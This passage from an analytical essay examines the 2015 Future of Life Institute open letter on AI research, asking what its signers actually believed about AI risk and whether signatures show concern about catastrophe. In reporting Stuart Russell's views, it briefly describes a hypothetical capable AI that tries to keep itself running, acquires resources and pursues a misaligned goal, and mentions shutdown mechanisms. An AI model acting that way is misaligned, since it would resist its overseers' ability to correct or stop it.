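FLI had also chosen whom to invite. Some guests came because they already worried about superintelligence, and others came for narrower reasons. Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of war at the University of Denver, came to speak about autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Both she and Yudkowsky signed the letter. The campaign welcomed the letter because its attachment listed autonomous weapons as a research topic.

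Of the 48 printed signers who were not AI researchers, 39 appear in the conference records, compared with only 28 of the 64 AI researchers. The other 36 AI researchers presumably signed without having been in San Juan. Two of them, Eric Horvitz and Peter Norvig, sat on the organising committee, and three worked at DeepMind, whose founders were also on the committee. The remaining 31 had no obvious connection to the conference.

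These 31 include Alan Mackworth, a former president of AAAI; Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research; and a specialist in robot vision at Imperial College London. Their signatures are better evidence that the letter appealed to AI researchers in general, since nobody had spent three days persuading them. But they are not a random sample. FLI or a colleague may have written to them personally, perhaps expecting them to agree.

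### Presidents, editors and the leaders of deep learning

The list was impressive mainly because of the offices its signers held. Thomas Dietterich was president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest meetings. Michael Wooldridge chaired the European coordinating committee for AI. Several former AAAI presidents also signed, including Mackworth, Horvitz and Tom Mitchell. Other signers included Dan Roth, who edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and Russell and Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook.

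Office-holders have reputations to protect, and they hear quickly if their colleagues think they have done something foolish. Since so many of them signed the letter, we can safely conclude that supporting this kind of research was respectable. This was new information in January 2015, and it would also have made signing easier for everyone who came later.

The presidents, Dietterich and Rossi, signed as individuals, and AAAI did not sign. Its magazine printed the text among the letters to the editor, which isn't an endorsement. Dietterich and Rossi didn't hold their posts because of their opinions about AI risk, so their signatures don't show what several thousand members thought.

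Many of the leaders also had closer ties to FLI than their titles suggested. All eleven members of the San Juan organising committee are among the 112. Rossi, one of them, joined FLI's scientific advisory board that same month, as Galef announced in the newsletter. Of the first 16 names on the list, eight had been on the committee, and three more (Dietterich and the two founders of Vicarious) had attended the San Juan meeting.

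The remaining five are Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Etzioni, and Guruduth Banavar of IBM. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were the leaders of deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers behind much of the recent progress in recognising speech and images. None of the three appears in the conference records. Their signatures were better evidence than anyone else's that the letter had reached the centre of the field. But signing didn't necessarily mean they were worried, and within weeks two of them told Popular Science that they weren't.

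### A thousand signatures out of how many?

A rough guess, based on the weapons letter, is that 1,000 AI researchers signed. The share of the field they made up depends on who counts as an AI researcher. A professor who publishes on machine learning clearly does, but a statistician who uses neural networks, a first-year doctoral student or an engineer who maintains a recommendation system might not.

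The list of names doesn't show what share of researchers signed. For example, 1,000 signatures would represent 20 percent of researchers if the field had 5,000 people, but only 2 percent if it had 50,000.

The people who signed may not have been much like those who didn't, because the signers selected themselves. A pollster chooses whom to ask and can record a "no", whereas an open letter lists only people who chose to sign and gives others no way to register disagreement. Researchers who cared about safety were more likely to hear about the letter, read it and fill in the form.

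The effect is easy to write down. If a share s of the field signed, and every signer supported safety research, then the share of the whole field that supported it is

s + (1 − s) × x

where x is the share of support among everyone else. The signatures give no information about x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Total support therefore lies between 20 and 100 percent in the field of 5,000, and between 2 and 100 percent in the field of 50,000. A longer list raises the minimum, but it never lowers the maximum.

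This calculation uses the one belief that every signer expressed. The minimum share is lower for a belief that only some signers held, such as a belief in a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If a quarter of the 1,000 signers held it, the minimum would be 5 percent of the smaller field and 0.5 percent of the larger.

We also don't know how many researchers had the chance to sign and thought about it. To take another invented example, 1,000 signatures would make the letter extremely popular with its readers if 1,250 researchers had read it. If 10,000 had read it, nine in ten would have decided against signing or not got round to it. FLI does not appear to have reported how many people it approached or how many refused, although this would have been more informative than the total number of signatures.

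The names of Russell, Hinton and Hassabis are enough to show that some leading AI researchers supported work on safety, however large the field is. The missing numbers matter for claims about "most AI researchers" or "the AI community".

### People who are not on the list

Anyone who uses the list as evidence against people worried about AI faces the same problem, because researchers who didn't sign may never have seen the letter. If 1,000 of 50,000 researchers signed but only 2,500 had read the letter, then 40 percent of its readers signed. It would be wrong to say that 98 percent of the field declined, because 47,500 researchers never made a decision.

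Twelve people in the conference booklet are not among the 112 signatories whose names the magazine printed. They include Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who gave the overview talk on human-level AI; the economist Robin Hanson; the neuroscientist Christof Koch; and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. If Conn was right that essentially everyone at the conference signed, most of the twelve must be on the full list. So the absence of a name from the magazine is very weak evidence that the person refused to sign.

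Absence from the full list would be stronger evidence, particularly for someone famous whom FLI had probably asked, but even then there are many possible reasons for not signing. Some people never sign open letters. A company lawyer such as Walker might avoid signing anything that touched on his employer's liability, whatever he thought of it. A researcher might like the letter but dislike FLI, or object to something in the attachment about autonomous weapons or the minimum wage. Others may have thought the research was a waste of money.

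Some researchers who thought that work on more capable AI should stop altogether could also have declined to sign because the letter did not include a call to slow down. Someone reading the list of signatures could not tell them apart from colleagues who had never thought about the matter.

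## What individual signers said they believed

Many of the best-known signers also gave interviews or published essays about AI between 2011 and 2016, so their signatures can be compared with their own words. The five claims set out earlier provide a scale for the comparison: safety research is worthwhile (claim 1), AI might surpass people (claim 2), this could be catastrophic (claim 3), the probability of catastrophe is substantial (claim 4), and reducing it should be a top priority (claim 5).

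Everyone who signed the letter endorsed claim 1. Shane Legg of DeepMind probably also believed claim 4. Several others said nothing that went beyond claim 1.

Most of these statements reached the public through writers who were arguing a case, so what each person said is a better guide to their beliefs than which writer quoted them. Popular Science's writer wanted to show that AI researchers were calm. In May 2015, Scott Alexander published a rival list in Slate Star Codex to show that many of them weren't. He included researchers who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". His list therefore includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to surpass humans by 2050 and looked forward to it. Alexander also counted people who had only called the subject important and worth studying.

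### Stuart Russell

Russell helped draft the letter, signed it first and was openly worried about AI. On his website, in a passage Alexander quoted, he argued in three lines that AI is likely to succeed, that "unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits", and that researchers should ask what they can do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. Elsewhere he wrote that capable machines with the wrong values could cause problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems if the machines are more capable than humans".

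In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell located the danger in machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, as measured by their own utility functions, rather than in "spooky emergent consciousness". He argued that a machine's utility function may not match human values, and that a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources. Both points also appear in the priorities document.

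In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell repeated Bostrom's example of an extremely capable machine that is told to make paperclips and covers the planet with them. He also described a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it puts the cat in the oven. Russell thought companies had a huge economic incentive to prevent accidents like the second one, because one or two would be enough to ruin the market for household robots. But he didn't know whether values that were good enough for a household robot would remain good enough as machines became more intelligent. Ordinary commercial pressure might solve much of the problem if they would, but otherwise somebody has to do research that companies won't pay for.

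These statements support claims 2 and 3. Russell thought AI still lacked two or three abilities, such as planning with abstract actions like "unlock the door". Once researchers had developed them, he said, it was "not clear to me that there would be any major obstacle" to human-level AI.

Claim 4 is harder to assess because Russell gave no probability of catastrophe. According to the notes in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he expected the effects of powerful AI to be large and probably positive on balance, with a very wide range of possible outcomes. That view is consistent with putting the chance of catastrophe at either 2 percent or 20 percent.

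On claim 5, Russell compared safety in AI to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as one of the main problems of their field. He also called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" in a lecture that Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), a co-founder of FLI, posted on the institute's website. So he wanted AI researchers to make safety a top priority, but he didn't say whether governments or donors should rank it above other problems, such as pandemics.

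Murray Shanahan, the Imperial College professor on the San Juan organising committee, was about to publish a book called *The Technological Singularity*. Its blurb, which Alexander also quoted, referred to "both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity". This fits claim 3, although blurbs exaggerate and this one doesn't indicate how likely Shanahan thought the threat was.

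### DeepMind's three founders

Shane Legg went further than Russell, and earlier. He defended his doctoral thesis at USI in Lugano on 17 June 2008, according to the university's notice, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). In the thesis's conclusion, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. He co-founded DeepMind two years later.

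In 2011 Legg answered questions for Less Wrong, a website whose readers were much concerned with AI risk. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which reprints a Business Insider profile from January 2017, quotes part of the interview and describes Legg as talking "very candidly". He put the probability of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he replied that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he gave "maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the top existential risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

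Even the lower figure would satisfy claim 4, but it applies only to badly made AI. If Legg thought AI was equally likely to be made well or badly, and that well-made AI was safe, his range for the overall risk would be 2.5 to 25 percent. He probably held claim 4, and he came close to holding claim 5 because he also thought the world should spend much more on reducing the risk.

Legg, however, had little faith in the safety research of the time. He argued that nobody could make human-level AI safe without some idea of how it would work, so purely abstract analysis would have a weak basis. Even someone who thought the danger was high could want research simply because nobody yet knew enough.

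He gave these answers more than three years before the letter, but there isn't much sign that he changed his mind. By the time of the Business Insider profile, he led DeepMind's work on AI safety, which included a "big red button" for stopping machines that behaved badly.

Legg's opinions weren't necessarily those of DeepMind or its other two founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The most interesting evidence about those two concerns DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014. Efrati (2014) reported the purchase and the creation of an ethics board together on 26 January, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, the deal was reportedly conditional on the board, though the writer had "no idea" what that meant in practice. Alexander wrote that all three founders had made the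 board a condition of joining Google.

A condition on DeepMind's sale to Google is better evidence of the founders' concern than a signature, because it might have cost them money. It may not have cost them much, though, because Facebook apparently wanted DeepMind too, which gave Google good reason to agree.

It is also hard to tell what DeepMind's founders were concerned about. In late 2014 Hassabis was setting up the ethics board "to consider dangers of AI", according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, but those dangers could include many besides extinction. He also got Google to promise never to put DeepMind's technology to military use, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Google has since abandoned the promise). Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google to accept an ethics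 and safety board, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's history of the company. The reviewer described Suleyman's concerns as "medium to large risks", including the risk that a recession in jobs would wreck tax revenues.

Knowing what the board discussed would help, but DeepMind kept this secret. The Guardian asked about the board several times over the years and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016. "We have convened our ethics board," Hassabis said, adding that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters. In a later interview, excerpted in *Linkpost TIME article*, he would neither confirm nor deny that the board from the Google deal existed.

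Hassabis clearly believed claim 2, since he was trying to build human-level AI and spoke in San Juan about how and when it might arrive. He probably believed claim 3 too. In 2018 he said that controlling advanced AI needed a lot more research, and he placed himself "in the middle" on existential risk, a remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. The ethics board is evidence that Suleyman believed claim 1 and had a general concern about AI's effects on society. None of this evidence is about the four other people at DeepMind among the 112 signers whose names *AI Magazine* printed.

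### Bart Selman's account of the letter

Bart Selman of Cornell is a good signer to start with when judging whether the signatures expressed alarm. He had helped to organise the San Juan conference, commented on the priorities document and co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, so few people were better placed to know the letter's purpose.

Selman talked to Popular Science the week the letter came out. The magazine reported him as saying that the letter was meant to "tamp down the hysteria" that journalists were trying to spread, while raising near-term concerns. This was a paraphrase by a writer with strong views about alarmist journalists, so Selman's own words are a safer guide. He complained that the popular press went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He and his colleagues were trying to show reporters that this was one thing people could worry about,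 "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

He did worry about software that pursues a sensible goal by bizarre means. He said people often give these systems "fairly high level goals", and he wanted research to make sure that the systems don't reach those goals by doing something "dramatically different than you could anticipate". The article's example is a mortgage company whose learning system digs too deeply into an applicant's data and breaks the law. Russell's robot makes a similar mistake with the cat. He and Russell agreed about what can go wrong, but not about how powerful the machine was likely to be when it happened.

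Selman doubted that a machine could suddenly make itself vastly more intelligent. His reason came from computational complexity, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem as the problem gets bigger. A task that is possible with unlimited resources may be impossible in practice. For example, if a planning program must check every combination of a set of yes-or-no decisions, each extra decision doubles the number of combinations. Thirty decisions produce about a billion combinations, and 50 produce about a million billion. A machine that redesigned itself to run a million times faster could therefore handle only 50 decisions in the time it once needed for 30. Selman added that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this "a little better" than newcomers.

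Russell had been in the field for about that long. He started thinking about the same difficulty during his doctoral research in the 1980s and drew a different conclusion. He told Quanta Magazine that perfectly rational planning is impossible because travelling to a conference and giving a talk takes something like 1.3 billion physical actions, and nobody could search through all the alternatives. People instead plan in large abstract steps, such as booking a flight, and leave the details until they reach the airport. A chess program also avoids a full search, by looking about a dozen moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting position is.

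Complexity rules out perfect decisions for people as well as machines, so a machine would only need better shortcuts than people use to outperform them. Selman's argument is stronger against a sudden explosion of intelligence than against superhuman machines in general. Legg had already said in 2011 that self-improvement might be very fast or might be impossible because of complexity, and he still put AI at the top of his list of risks.

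Selman expected AI to match people within 10 or 20 years at some tasks, such as recognising speech and images. He said it was "much less clear" whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and he thought there might be fundamental barriers.

Selman didn't rule out runaway AI, and he was happy for "a few people" to work on defining the problem. He compared them with theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of some cosmic cataclysm. On the scale of five claims, he held claim 1 and a very mild version of claim 3, but didn't commit to claim 2.

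A few days at most after this interview, Musk announced his donation and said in a video that one could construct scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". He and Selman had signed the same letter and spoken in the same session in San Juan less than two weeks earlier.

Selman probably meant mainstream AI researchers by "us". He may well have been right about them, but he was estimating his colleagues' opinions as well as giving his own. If he meant the people behind the letter, he was wrong about Russell and Legg, who sat on the organising committee with him.

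Krakovna gave the magazine a slightly different account. She was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence, and said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines. One of the headlines that annoyed people close to the letter was "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn", which Tilli (2015) quotes along with a few others in *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*.

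Krakovna's objection to the coverage doesn't mean that she thought superintelligence was harmless. Less than five months later, she was publicising Russell's call to reorient the whole field. She, Selman and Russell could all support the same short letter while hoping for different results from it. Most of the thousands who signed later had not spoken to any of them and had to guess its purpose.

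### Signers who approved of the research and weren't alarmed

Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious, were among the 15 or so most prominent signers and were even calmer than Selman. Soon after the letter, Popular Science asked Phoenix how much time and money Vicarious devoted to guarding against superintelligence. The magazine's writer concluded from his reply that the company wasn't doing anything about it.

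George gave his own view in the print edition of Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. He said AI researchers were "a long way away from building anything that could be a concern" to the public, and had an obligation to explain the difference between "Hollywood and reality". The headline of George's (2016) opinion piece in *Fortune*, *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, suggests he was no gloomier a year later. Both founders held claim 1, and neither said anything in these interviews that supports claim 3. George had commented on the priorities document, which covers containment and shutdown, so ignorance of the agenda can't explain his calm.

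Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that the dystopian vision of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A machine can be very good at answering questions without having any goals of its own. Yann LeCun of Facebook drew the same distinction in Popular Science.

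This is a reasonable reply to films about robot uprisings, but it answers only part of Russell's argument. Russell's machine only needs to choose actions that serve a goal somebody gave it, not projects of its own, and many companies would pay for a machine that did this well. Russell accepted that the distinction mattered. He told GiveWell that a superintelligent theorem-prover, which only judges whether statements are true, would be less dangerous than an agent that makes decisions, because people would have to act on what it told them. He thought it would also be less useful. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people would be content to build the safer machine.

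LeCun thought human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, so superintelligence didn't matter for the foreseeable future. He called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Yoshua Bengio of Montreal said people in his field were bothered by "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it might put off investors and students, and that people who believed in an extreme danger to humanity "might take people like us as targets". Popular Science highlighted a remark from its interviews that researchers were still far from building a machine with the intelligence of a mouse.

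Neither LeCun nor Bengio opposed safety research. About a year later, in an interview quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, Bengio was asked whether it was important to think now about the eventual consequences of AI. "Absolutely," he replied. "We ought to be talking about these things." In the discussion that followed, one commenter wrote that both men considered advanced AI far from imminent but approved of people thinking about its long-term safety. A doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved".

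*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir, has a similar story. Its author remembered several leaders of deep learning, including Bengio and LeCun, playing down the danger just as their long-neglected methods were starting to work. Bengio soon went from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it. The author disagreed with these men at the time and was writing many years later, so the wording may be unreliable. The author and the student may also be the same person, in which case their agreement adds little. But if Bengio still regarded catastrophic risk as nonsense in January 2015, he signed the letter anyway. His public statements support claim 1 in early 2015 and a mild form of claim 3 a year later.

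The beliefs of Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, are easier to identify, because their joint article of October 2015 supported claim 3 but not claim 4. In 2014, Russell suggested that GiveWell talk to Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan and Bostrom about AI risk, so he evidently didn't think people had to be alarmed about it to be worth consulting.

What the other famous signers did or said at other times is weak evidence of what they believed when they signed. Peter Norvig of Google helped to organise the San Juan conference, so he presumably thought the subject deserved a conference, but that doesn't show that he believed claim 4. Geoffrey Hinton became well known for his warnings after 2022, but they are no guide to what he believed when he signed in January 2015.

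### What senior researchers told Russell in private

Researchers may have been more worried than they said publicly. Alexander quoted Russell's report that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern" were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If this was true of many researchers, the calm interviews would be a poor guide to what they believed.

Worried researchers had good reasons to keep quiet. Russell told GiveWell in February 2014 that some people still viewed long-term AI risk as less than serious, and that experts sometimes took any mention of it as a technophobic attack on their field. Andrew Davison, a robot-vision specialist at Imperial College London, signed the letter without having been in San Juan. He wrote on his website that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years and that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic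 camp" about the consequences, but he began by apologizing for "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Bengio's remark about investors and students suggests another motive, since a researcher who sounded frightened might damage the whole field's funding.

Russell was also an obvious person to confide in, because he had co-written the textbook that most of the field used and was known to take such worries seriously. But this biases his sample. Worried researchers had a reason to seek him out, while those who thought the concern was silly could change the subject or politely agree that it was important. Russell was also trying to win colleagues over, and people who are doing that tend to remember the encouraging conversations.

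His report is also vague. It gives no names or numbers, so it is unclear how many people he had in mind. Taking an issue "very seriously" could mean believing that catastrophe is likely, or only that somebody competent should look into it. Horvitz and Dietterich took loss of control seriously in the second sense and said so publicly.

Musk's description of the leading AI companies shows how second-hand reports can be wrong. He wrote that they recognised the danger of superintelligence and had "taken great steps to ensure safety". He had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, so he might have been expected to know. But a journalist asked Phoenix and learned that Vicarious was taking no such steps. Musk may have been thinking of DeepMind, but readers could not have known that from his statement.

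Russell's later report doesn't quite match what he told GiveWell in early 2014. He said then that the field paid little attention to long-term risk, partly because most experts were busy with nearer problems. He had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and come away thinking that most people in AI weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances. Both accounts could be accurate if opinions were changing quickly, and he introduced the later report with "what I'm finding", which suggests the findings were recent. Bostrom's book and the San Juan conference both came in the year after the GiveWell conversation.

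Later public statements expressed the opposite view. In 2016 a panel assembled by Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objected in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was surprised that serious AI researchers would make such a claim and asked what could have motivated it. A few worried colleagues could easily have had no say in that sentence, but it would be odd if most senior people privately disagreed with it and let it through. Such denials can't count as further evidence of hidden fear either, because someone who explains both silence and denial that way can't learn anything from what researchers say in public.

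Given Russell's report, it is fairly likely that at least a few senior researchers were more worried in 2015 than they had admitted. The report doesn't show who they were, whether they signed the letter or how likely they thought catastrophe was. Selman had the opposite impression, that superintelligence wasn't much of a worry "for us", but this is similarly weak evidence about anyone except Selman.

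### The statements side by side

The last column gives the strongest claim that a person's words or actions support, which may be weaker than what the person believed.

| Signer | Statement or action | Date and source | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Misaligned AI might cause "species-ending problems"; the field needs reorienting | By May and June 2015; Slate Star Codex, Krakovna | 3, and 5 as a priority for AI researchers |
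| Shane Legg | Perhaps a 5 to 50 percent chance of extinction from badly made AI; the century's top risk | 2011; Less Wrong interview | Probably 4, and close to 5 |
| Demis Hassabis | Set up an ethics board to consider AI's dangers | 2014 to January 2016; 9to5Google, The Guardian | 2, probably 3 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Pressed Google to accept an ethics and safety board | 2014; *Book review* | 1 |
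| Murray Shanahan | Book advertised as describing an "existential threat" and opportunity | By May 2015; Slate Star Codex | 3 |
| Andrew Davison | Superhuman AI possible in 20 to 30 years; not very optimistic about it | By May 2015; Slate Star Codex | 2 |
| Eric Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich | Investigate loss of control even if the risk is very small and distant | October 2015; *Rise of Concerns about AI* | 3 |
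| Bart Selman | Superintelligence "not that big of a worry for us"; a few people could study it | January 2015; Popular Science | 1, and a very mild form of 3 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Worried about fear-mongering; later, "we ought to be talking about these things" | Early 2015 and about a year later; Popular Science, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* | 1, then a mild form of 3 |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI remote; long-term safety still worth thinking about | Early 2015 and about a year later; Popular Science, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* | 1, and a mild form of 3 |
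| Oren Etzioni | The dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy | By May 2015; Marginal Revolution | 1 |
| Dileep George | AI researchers are a long way from building anything that could concern the public | Early 2015; Popular Science | 1 |
| Scott Phoenix | Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence | Early 2015; Popular Science | 1 |

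## Whether the signatures support the conclusion drawn from them

Shane Legg and Dileep George both signed the letter, although Legg feared human extinction and George saw nothing yet for the public to worry about. Nobody could tell from a signature alone which view a researcher agreed with. Within a day of the letter's release, however, journalists were attributing fears to the signers.

### Headlines in the first week

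In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published by CNET on 12 January, Statt (2015) wrote that a supercomputer able to enslave mankind was decades away, but that experts were already working to prevent the worst "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people". He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter contains no pledge and no plan to coordinate anything, and the signers didn't say that machines would ever become smarter than people.

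The BBC News article was more careful than its headline about "reining in" research. It mentioned job losses in the short term and, in the long term, limits on the damage a system could do if it broke down while running infrastructure. The frightening claim, that AI could "spell the end of the human race", came from an interview Hawking had given in December. The BBC said so, but a hurried reader could easily have attributed the claim to the letter.

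Popular Science singled out both headlines and accused the journalists of lying. Its writer complained that neither outlet had quoted any of the researchers who helped with the letter and both had used old remarks by Musk and Hawking instead.

Vice's *Artificial Intelligence Might Not Kill Us After All* treated the open letter as good news. Its writer found the letter "more positive" than earlier warnings by Hawking and some of the other signers that creating AI might be the last thing humanity did. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* had an alarming headline, but the article was calm and explained that nobody was asking for a ban. It also said the signers wanted "responsible oversight", which they hadn't asked for. The calmest account may be the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence*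 (2015), which mentioned FLI's interest in existential risk without suggesting that the university's two signers shared it.

All these writers were discussing the same four-paragraph letter. Those who wrote about danger took the idea from the attachment, from FLI's mission or from what famous signers had said elsewhere. Whether the signatures show concern about catastrophe depends largely on whether readers were justified in using those sources to interpret them.

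### Later uses of the signatures

In his May 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander wrote that DeepMind's three founders had signed "the Future of Life Institute petition on AI risks". The word "risk" does not appear in the letter. A reader who knew the letter only from that phrase would have imagined a very different text, probably one describing the risks and how serious they were.

Alexander's case hardly depended on the letter. He mentioned it in only one entry on his list of worried researchers, alongside the founders' demand for an ethics board at Google. For the other entries he relied on what people had said or written themselves, which was a better method.

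Open Philanthropy cited the letter in its August 2015 overview of AI risk, published by GiveWell, and was more careful about what the signatures meant. Its staff noted that the attached document listed loss of control as one topic among many, and they were "uncertain" how far the signers saw themselves as supporting research on that topic in particular. They argued that there was reason for concern either way. If the signers did mean to support it, people with relevant expertise thought the problem worth studying. If they didn't, they had signed a letter recommending the document without adding a disclaimer, which suggested that they hadn't engaged with the question. In that case, the people best placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so.

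Open Philanthropy drew the same conclusion from opposite facts, which is a little suspicious. But it had also considered a third possibility, that researchers had looked into the problem and found a good reason to dismiss it, and had contacted senior computer scientists to look for such a reason. The inference from the missing disclaimer to a lack of engagement is weaker, because few people attach disclaimers to a letter they broadly like. Bart Selman had engaged with the question enough to have an argument against a sudden intelligence explosion, and he signed anyway. A lack of engagement would also be a reason to study the danger, not a reason to think it is large.

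Further down the same page, the staff omitted this caveat when they asked whether anyone could make progress on these risks. They wrote that many researchers in machine learning "have recommended expanded research in this field". That is true only if the signers were recommending the long-term part of the attachment, and the staff had just said they were uncertain about that.

The drafters also cited the signatures. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, accused people like them of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda "in two open letters". The second letter, on autonomous weapons, probably supplied most of those signatures, and a researcher could want such weapons banned without endorsing research on superintelligence.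 The signatures were still excellent evidence against the charge of Luddism, because the heads of several corporate AI laboratories had signed the first letter, which took further progress for granted.

### The argument in four steps

People rarely wrote out how they got from the signatures to a conclusion about catastrophe. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Leading AI researchers signed the letter.
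2. Signing it expressed concern about the dangers of AI.
3. The dangers of AI include catastrophe.
4. So leading AI researchers were concerned about catastrophe.

The first step is true if it means that some leading researchers signed. If it means that leading researchers as a group signed, nobody knows whether it is true, because nobody has counted the researchers who saw the letter and didn't sign. I think an outsider still has good reason to look into something that worries Russell, Hinton and Hassabis, whatever the average researcher thinks. But this defence of the argument depends on what they believed, which the first step doesn't establish.

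The second step is harder to judge, because people sign letters for many reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signers of FLI's March 2023 letter why they had signed. That letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and its language was far more alarming than the 2015 letter's. The students emailed 143 people and got 37 contributions, 21 of them from conversations. Few of the signers claimed to agree with even most of the letter, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of it warned about. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, who is also one of the 112 printed signers of the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line" of the later one, and an anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

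This was a course paper about a different letter. It was not peer-reviewed, and its small sample consisted of people who chose to reply. But if people will sign an alarming letter without being alarmed themselves, it is risky to infer alarm from signatures on a mild one like the 2015 letter.

On the other hand, everyone Struckman and Kupiec interviewed agreed with the 2023 letter to some extent and was worried about something, whether misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. It would also be odd to recommend research on making AI do what we want if you were certain that it always would. So the second step is true if "concern" can be mild and "danger" can mean any kind of harm. The 2015 signatures are better evidence than the 2023 ones in one respect, because the 2015 letter was so short and general that signers had little to disagree with, and most of them probably believed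 what it said.

The third step is also true, provided that catastrophe is possible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the second step "the dangers of AI" means some danger, and in the third it means the whole range of dangers. Similarly, a parent who signs a petition for a safer road outside a school is worried about traffic accidents, and traffic accidents include exploding fuel tankers, but the parent may never have thought about fuel tankers.

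Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and one of the early signers, was concerned about AI, but catastrophe was not his main reason. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, he explained the letter's aim with the example of AI that makes society more prosperous, "even for those put out of work". He thought that AI capable of threatening society's future was probably still some way off. He wrote that researchers had been predicting it in 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years, and that most of them, including him, would still give the same answer. He considered climate change and the financial crisis more imminent dangers, though he was organising a debate on autonomous weapons that same month.

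### The company the signers kept

A defender can repair the argument by claiming that signing this letter expressed concern about catastrophe, even though the text didn't mention it. People often communicate more than their words literally mean, and the circumstances in January 2015 suggest that the signers may have done so. Several news reports mentioned that FLI existed to reduce existential risk. On the day the letter was released, CSER named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk among the signers. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon three months earlier, and Hawking had warned about the end of the human race just a month before. Even Walsh introduced the letter as a response to "such concerns", meaning Musk's and Hawking's.

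A researcher who thought the letter's concerns were nonsense had a good reason not to sign, since another respected name would help people they thought were wrong. The defender concludes that those who did sign must have thought the concerns had some merit.

This is a good reply, and it is strongest for two groups of signers. The first is the people who had heard Bostrom and Musk in person in San Juan. A participant's notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) describes the letter as "circulated at the conference", so these people knew whose letter it was. The second is everyone who signed after the first headlines, when it was obvious how some journalists would interpret another name on the list.

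The signers of the Future of Life Institute letter held mixed views, so signing it alongside Yudkowsky doesn't show that a researcher shared his worries. Yudkowsky himself signed alongside LeCun and Etzioni, and nobody inferred that he had stopped worrying. The printed order of names probably isn't the order in which people signed, so we can't be certain which names each signer could see. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio may not have known exactly whom they were joining.

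Russell thought that misaligned machines might cause species-ending problems, but the mild letter he and others drafted mentions nothing of the kind. The drafters most likely wanted support from researchers who would have refused to sign anything stronger. If so, they succeeded, as the list contains many such researchers. Vice's writer knew about FLI's mission and Hawking's warnings, and concluded from their contrast with the letter that the signers were being moderate.

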